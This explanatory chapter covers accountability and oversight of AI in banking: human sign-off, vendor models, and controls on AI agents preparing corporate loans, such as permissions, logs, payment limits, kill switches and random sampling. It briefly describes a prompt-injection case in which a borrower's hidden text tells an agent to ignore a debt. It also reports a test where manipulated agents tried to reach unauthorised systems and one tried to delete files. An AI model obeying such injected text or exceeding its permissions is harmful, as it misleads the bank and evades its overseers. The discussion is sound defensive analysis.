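In the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 84% of British financial firms using AI had a person accountable for their overall approach to it. When asked who was accountable for particular uses and their results, 72% of firms named executive leadership, 64% named developers and data scientists, and 57% named the business teams using the AI. Most named at least three people or groups. Sharing accountability can work well if each has a separate job, as in the loan model example, but each can also easily assume that another has checked.

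Far fewer firms, 34%, said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46% said they partly understood it. Although these figures cover slightly different groups of firms, at least two-fifths of those using AI must have named someone accountable for it without fully understanding it. This is not necessarily a failure, since chief executives answer for many things they could not build. But the accountable person must depend on someone who does understand the system, and firms attributed much of their lack of understanding to AI bought from outside suppliers.

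The more serious objection is that the person who signs may have had little control over the result. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame and so protect the reputation of the technology and its designers.

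One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Operators received much of the blame, but a light on their control panel had led them to believe that a stuck-open valve was closed. Elish chose accidents that illustrate the idea, so her examples show that blame can fall on the wrong person but not how often it does.

A bank can easily create the same situation. The reviewer in the earlier example had 500 cases a week and signed about 180 wrong recommendations a year. Giving each case half an hour would take 250 hours a week, or nearly seven people. The manager who set the workload therefore had far more control over those 180 errors than the reviewer. If the bank disciplines the reviewer and keeps the workload the same, the next reviewer will probably miss about as many.

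Regulators sometimes hold the bank responsible, however, rather than the person who made the mistake. After the trading error at Citigroup, they fined the firm for its weak controls, even though the trader had typed the wrong number and dismissed the warnings.

Defenders of human sign-off reply that someone whose name is on a decision has a reason to take care. Some evidence from lending supports this. The Zhejiang lender's officers, who made the final decisions, seemed to use soft information better once the lender also judged them on defaults. Staff who have less control or fear blame more may protect themselves instead, as when German advisers hesitated to override the system or reviewers of AI-priced loans charged more.

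A signature is therefore good evidence of accountability only if the signer could have found the problem and had the power to act on it. An underwriter can fairly answer for ignoring a payslip in the file, but the manager who sets the caseload should answer for the share of errors that a rushed team misses. A sign-off alone can reveal little about the review. In a footnote to its November framework, for example, the OCC discloses that AI helped prepare the document and that "a human" reviewed, edited and approved it. The footnote does not name the person or describe what they checked.

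### What a bank can pass to a vendor

A bank can pay another company to build, run and even validate its credit model, but it keeps its duties to regulators and applicants. If the bank refuses Clara credit based on a vendor's model, it still has to give her whatever reasons and review the law requires.

Contracts can shift some of the cost to the vendor, but often only a small part. Suppose a vendor's model predicts a 4% default rate on 100,000 loans and the true rate is 4.5%. The 500 extra defaults, at £6,000 each, cost the bank £3 million. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to its annual fee of £200,000, the bank bears about 93% of the loss.

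Vendors may also refuse to reveal a model's code, training data or methods. In their April guidance, the US agencies still recommend that the bank validate the model, or have someone else do so, and compare its predictions with actual results. A bank can do much of this without seeing inside the model. It can score old loans whose outcomes it knows, or change one fact in an application and see how the estimate changes. It can also score the same 1,000 old applications every week. If their average estimated probability of default drops from 4% to 3.4%, the vendor has probably changed the model, and the bank should find out why before relying on it further.

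A bank that skips these checks has only the vendor's word that the model works. The FCA warned of overreliance on AI providers when it published its October examples, according to O’Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers*.

In September, US banking agencies proposed looser guidance on outside suppliers. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), examiners would give weight to a bank's own reasonable judgement of the risks, and banks might not need to keep a full list of low-risk suppliers. Banks would remain liable for what suppliers do when carrying out regulated activities for them. The agencies are accepting comments until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

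One bank can do little about a supplier that most of its competitors also use. In the 2024 survey, the three most common model suppliers made up 44% of all the suppliers that firms named, up from 18% in 2022. UK regulators can oversee a supplier directly if the Treasury designates it as critical to the financial system. The Treasury Committee wanted the major AI and cloud companies designated by the end of 2026, but in April Breeden wrote that Treasury officials were still gathering evidence and had not designated any. Designation would let regulators examine weaknesses that no single bank has the leverage to investigate, but each bank would still answer for its own lending decisions.

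## Overseeing AI agents when no one can check every step

A conventional credit model gives a reviewer one estimate to check for each applicant. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps on a single file, some of which change the bank's records or send money. Nobody has time to check them all, so banks and regulators are looking for other ways to keep agents under control.

### How agents prepare a corporate loan

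Suppose a packaging company asks a bank for a £5 million loan to extend its factory, and the bank uses AI agents to prepare the credit review. They also carry out customer due diligence, which means checking who owns and controls the company and whether it might be laundering money.

| Step | What the agents do | What a person can check | What the person may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather documents | Collect accounts, contracts and company-register entries | Whether the file contains everything on the bank's checklist | A document not on the list, such as a guarantee of a sister company's debts |
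| Extract figures | Copy profits, debts and ownership shares | Each figure against the page it came from | A note on another page that changes what the figure means |
| Draft the analysis | Calculate ratios, search sanctions lists and write a summary | The arithmetic and the argument | Evidence the agents left out |
| Recommend a decision | Propose loan terms, or clear the customer | Whether the recommendation follows from the draft | How easily an earlier mistake could have changed it |
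| Update records | Enter the loan, the risk rating and the next review date | The entries on the screen | Changes in connected systems |

The accounts show £1.2 million a year available for loan payments, and the new loan would require £800,000 a year. That gives a ratio of 1.5, above the bank's minimum of 1.25. But a note on page 31 shows that £300,000 of the money came from selling a warehouse, which the company can't do again. Without that money, the ratio is 1.125 and the loan fails the test.

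If the agent misses a note in the accounts, an underwriter who reads its draft will find correct arithmetic and a sensible argument. To catch the mistake, the underwriter would have to read the accounts, which is the work the agent was supposed to save.

The due-diligence check can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a company owner has the same name as someone on a sanctions list, and the agent dismisses the match because the dates of birth differ. If the company register has the wrong date, the summary will wrongly report no matches. The bank can reduce this risk by requiring the agent to list every match it dismissed and explain why.

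Small error rates add up over many steps. If each step is independent and 99% reliable, an agent gets all the steps right about 90% of the time over ten steps and about 37% of the time over 100. To get all 100 steps right in 99% of files, it would need to be about 99.99% reliable on each step.

In practice, the steps aren't independent. If the mistakes all fell in the same few files, such as those with badly scanned accounts, as many as 99% of the ten-step files could be free of errors, and the bank could send the difficult files to a person. Some mistakes are also harmless. But an early mistake can carry through to later steps, as with the warehouse sale, and leave a file with many statements that agree with each other but are wrong.

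The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, describes an assistant built by a regional bank in its June 2026 consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The assistant uses generative AI to extract figures and draft credit proposals for small and medium-sized firms. Preparing a preliminary proposal used to take more than a day and now takes 15 minutes.

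The assistant was over 80% accurate at extracting financial data. If each figure had exactly an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, a file with ten figures would be entirely correct only 11% of the time. Staff who approve loans rated more than 70% of the generated content as valuable reference material. In tests, the assistant matched manual review at spotting inconsistent data and signs of fraud, though the FSB does not give the number of test cases. These results support using the assistant to prepare a file for an underwriter, but 80% accuracy is far too low for it to approve loans alone.

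Checking every step would also use up much of the time the agent saves. If an agent took 300 steps and a person needed a minute to check each one, the check would take five hours.

### How regulators came to doubt human review of every output

Participants in the Bank of England's roundtables in late 2025 questioned whether a human in the loop could work for agents. The Artificial Intelligence Consortium, which the Bank and the FCA chair jointly and which includes bankers, technology companies and academics, discussed the same problem in February 2026. Its members said that keeping a human in the loop may become "increasingly strained" as firms adopt agents and use them in markets as well as back offices, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). One member expected errors to become so numerous and varied that firms might have to monitor the parts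 of a system in real time, instead of only its outputs.

In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, from the trade publication Risk.net, reported that officials from the Bank of England and the FSB thought human oversight of individual outputs was not enough to manage the risks of generative AI. The officials wanted firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have done before they used AI.

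Breeden (2026), deputy governor of the Bank of England, told central bankers in her 30 June speech *Agents of change* that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic". She said more sophisticated frameworks for governance and accountability may be needed. Her examples were agents that trade in financial markets or shop for customers, and she did not argue against having a person approve a £5 million loan.

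The FSB still lists human approval of every decision as an option when accuracy matters more than speed. Its example is a health insurance claim, and a large corporate loan seems to qualify too. For highly autonomous agents, the FSB describes a "human-in-command", who decides how much autonomy the agent has and sets its limits but does not approve each action. It considers real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions impractical as the use of agents grows. Even when machines do most of the monitoring, the FSB expects firms and individuals to remain accountable.

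The FSB's final report, published on 15 October, includes added material on AI agents, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The report recommends 12 voluntary practices, including human supervision in proportion to an application's risk, complexity and autonomy.

These officials and industry representatives were mostly judging what is practical. Several Consortium members work for banks or AI suppliers that would benefit from cheaper oversight, and according to the minutes, members' views should not be treated as a sign of future policy. Their judgement fits the evidence on automation bias and hurried reviewers, but it does not prove that controlling the process works better. Responsibility for a whole process can also become vague. If nobody designed a step for reading the notes to the accounts, the person who owns the process should answer for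 the warehouse error, and the bank needs to assign that responsibility before it makes the loan.

### Singapore's guidelines

The US guidance on model risk excludes AI agents, but the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, includes them in the guidelines it issued on 7 October 2026. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that MAS expects clear accountability for AI risks but lets firms tailor their approach to their level of risk. Firms must also answer for AI that other companies develop or run for them, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

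Firms have until October 2027 to meet MAS's expectations on oversight and risk management systems, and until October 2028 to meet those on controls over an AI system's life cycle, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks new regulations. Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) explains that the 2025 draft treated human oversight as one of these life-cycle controls. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that MAS also plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on agents.

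MAS and a group of financial firms have proposed a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), where "runtime" means while the agent is working. Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) dates the proposal to 3 July. Under the framework, agents could face more safety checks before they carry out a task, according to CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026).

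Customers have started to use agents too. Goh (2026) reports in *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* that in November the head of MAS, Chia Der Jiun, warned people against sharing these details with agents because safeguards were still too weak. An agent that logs in with a customer's password looks to the bank like the customer, so the bank cannot apply stricter limits to it. MAS plans a common "know your agent" protocol that would let banks check an agent's identity and authority.

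### Limiting what an agent can do

A bank that cannot check every step can at least limit the damage a bad step could do. In *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, Cao (2026) argues that banks need to establish the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene.

The simplest restriction is to give an agent only the permissions its task requires. An agent that reads company accounts does not need permission to change a customer's address or delete a file. DIGIT describes a test at a large life insurer in which people could manipulate agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no authority to use. One agent tried to delete data files. Telling an agent not to do such things may fail when someone manipulates it, so the systems it connects to should block unauthorized requests.

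Permissions do not prevent an agent from misusing the access it needs. The agent in the loan example has to read whatever the packaging company sends. In an attack known as prompt injection, a dishonest borrower could hide text in a document telling the agent to ignore one of the company's debts. The agent would then write a misleading analysis without exceeding its permissions.

The FSB also suggests human approval for transactions above a certain value. A limit on each payment is not enough, because an agent with a limit of £10,000 could lose £500,000 through 50 payments. A daily limit of £50,000 across all its payments would cap these losses at £50,000 a day. Neither limit prevents errors that involve no payment, such as clearing a customer who should have failed the sanctions check.

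A bank can also require a person's approval only for steps that it can't undo. Suppose an underwriter has 45 minutes to review a file with 300 steps. Checking them all would leave nine seconds for each. If only three steps need approval, such as releasing the loan, closing an account and reporting a customer to the authorities, the underwriter can spend 15 minutes on each.

A bank cannot always easily tell which steps belong on that list. It can reverse a refusal the next day, but the packaging company may already have lost the contract that the new factory was for. A wrong risk rating is easy to correct, but by then another system may have used it to freeze the company's account. An underwriter who approves the release of the loan depends on all the earlier steps, so they need to see the original financial accounts as well as the agent's summary.

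People can also approve the rules an agent proposes instead of checking each case. The FSB describes a large international bank whose agent looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to detect them. The bank's fraud analysts approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped write or update three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. The bank's fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the first half of its 2026 financial year compared with a year earlier, but there was no control group, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

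Reviewing proposed rules is a good use of the analysts' time, because they can test a rule on past payments before approving it. If a rule would have stopped 1,000 payments last month and only 20 of them were fraudulent, the analysts can reject it. But if they approve a bad rule, it will affect far more customers than a bad decision about one payment.

### Automatic checks, logs and off switches

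Software can check every file, which people cannot. It can recalculate each ratio, confirm that assets equal liabilities plus equity, and compare the company number across documents. These checks would catch many copying errors but miss the warehouse sale, because the accounts balance whether or not the company can repeat the sale.

Another AI system could read the accounts separately and flag any disagreement. If two systems each misread 1% of figures independently, both will misread the same figure only 0.01% of the time. If they use the same model and share half of their mistakes, both will be wrong about 0.5% of the time, so the second system will catch only half of the first's errors. The FSB thinks detecting agents' mistakes may sometimes require another agent, but a bank should test whether the two make different mistakes before it relies on the second to check the first.

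Complete logs help a bank find out what went wrong. The FSB recommends recording the data and tools an agent used, its reasoning for each decision it made by itself, and the result. It also suggests giving each agent its own identifier. With such records, a bank that discovers the warehouse error could search for other files where the agent never opened the notes to the accounts.

A log might also show that an agent is looking at customer records it does not need. But it cannot prove that an agent that opened page 31 properly considered what was there, and the FSB accepts that logs do not give a full explanation. Logs are also useless in an emergency if nobody acts on them, as with the 284 alerts at Citigroup.

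The bank needs a way to stop the agent in an emergency. Suppose a faulty agent sends 600 payments a minute, averaging £50. If staff take 14 minutes to stop it, as long as the Citigroup trader took to cancel the mistaken order, it will have sent £420,000. Consortium members noted that agents may act too fast for the usual escalation procedures and kill switches. An automatic daily limit is therefore a useful backup.

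Stopping an agent can also do harm. If the bank halts the loan agent after it has released the £5 million but before it has registered the bank's claim on the factory, the loan has no collateral. Some Consortium members worried that a kill switch used to turn off a faulty system could also hold up payments across the financial system. The FSB's alternative is to move work from the agent to people in stages.

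A bank should therefore practise stopping its agents before it has to. A test could show how long the agents take to stop, which tasks they leave half finished, and whether staff can do the work by hand. Some staff may have lost the skills to do so, and the FSB's final report lists deskilling among the risks of AI.

### What a random sample can reveal

Staff can also review a random sample of finished files in full. Suppose agents complete 100,000 due-diligence checks a year and make a serious error in 1% of them. A random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of these errors. If the error rate is 0.1%, the chance is only about 26%, and the bank would need a sample of about 3,000 to raise it to 95%. At half an hour a file, the larger sample would take 1,500 hours to review instead of 150.

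Including a bad file in the sample is not enough, because the reviewer also has to recognise the error.

| Share of files with an error | Chance that 300 files include an error | Chance of finding one if reviewers recognise 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 59% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 9% |

A clean sample is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. If reviewers recognise every error and find none in 300 files, the bank can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If they recognise only 30% of errors, the bank can have the same confidence only that the rate is below about 3.3%, or 3,300 bad files a year. The bank could estimate its reviewers' recognition rate by planting errors in the files they check.

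At an error rate of 1%, the 300 sampled files will contain about three errors, and correcting those leaves almost 1,000 in the rest. Sampling is most useful when staff find the cause of an error and use the logs to trace other files with the same fault. The FSB suggests that staff who did not design the system should monitor it. They are less likely to explain away its mistakes.

Random sampling suits large numbers of similar files. A bank with 200 corporate borrowers shouldn't rely on a sample of ten, because a single mistake among the other 190 could cost millions. It can have a person read the original documents for every large loan and use sampling for routine due diligence.

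### When many banks use the same models

All these controls apply to one bank at a time. If many banks use the same model, they could all follow their own procedures and still make the same mistake.

Suppose five banks lend to packaging companies, and each bank's model has a 5% chance in any year of greatly overestimating the industry's risk. If the models fail independently, the chance that all five do so in the same year is about one in 3.2 million. If the banks share one model, it is one in 20. Sharing a model lowers the chance that at least one bank is wrong from 23% to 5%. But a sound company can still borrow from the other four banks if only one is wrong, whereas if all five are wrong, it may run out of cash and default, which would make the model's forecast look correct.

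Consortium members warned that failures could spread within and between firms even where the models differ, because the firms depend on shared technology and their systems act quickly and autonomously. Suppliers can also change their products at short notice, which could alter how several banks' agents behave on the same day.

In July 2024, a faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. Breeden cites the outage as an example of disruption from software updates. It shows how a shared supplier can disrupt many firms at once, but it is not evidence about how AI agents behave, because the fault was in conventional software.

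The closest documented event in lending occurred in March 2020, when online small-business lenders' models became unreliable and the lenders all cut credit at about the same time. However, the pandemic alone could explain why they did so together.

The idea that agents will worsen a crisis by reacting alike is still a forecast. Breeden said agents could amplify market swings if they respond similarly to the same trigger, but she cited no case of this. She also said trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. In the August *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) warned of a possible disorderly fall in markets and of the risks from the most advanced AI.

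Some Consortium members asked whether AI adds a new danger, since algorithms have traded for years. Others replied that AI works at a different scale and, unlike traditional algorithms, may respond differently to the same situation. The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which design features lead agents to herd. The simulations could provide better evidence than either side has now, though they may leave out much of what happens in a real panic.

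### Would human review slow a crisis?

If a person had to approve each trade in a fast market, either the approval would come too late or the bank couldn't use agents at all. Breeden suggests considering automatic circuit breakers, which would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI caused a meltdown.

Lending is slower, so people have more chance to intervene. Suppose a bank's agents recommend cutting the credit lines of 2,000 companies overnight. Reviewing each case for 20 minutes would take 667 hours, or a full week's work for 19 people. The bank could instead hold any change affecting more than 100 borrowers in a day until a senior manager reviews it. The manager could ask what had changed and learn, for example, that the supplier had updated its model the day before.

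A pause for a manager's review would help only if the manager had information beyond the model's output. Managers at five banks who read the same forecast and the same news might all agree to cut lending. People panicked together in financial crises long before banks had AI. A manager also can't see what other banks' agents are about to do, but a central bank that collects data from all of them might notice the pattern.

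Competition gives banks a reason to remove the pause. If the packaging industry really is failing, a bank that waits a week for its reviewers will lose more than the banks that cut credit first. A regulator could require every bank to wait, but banks would then have to keep lending for another week to some companies that could not repay.
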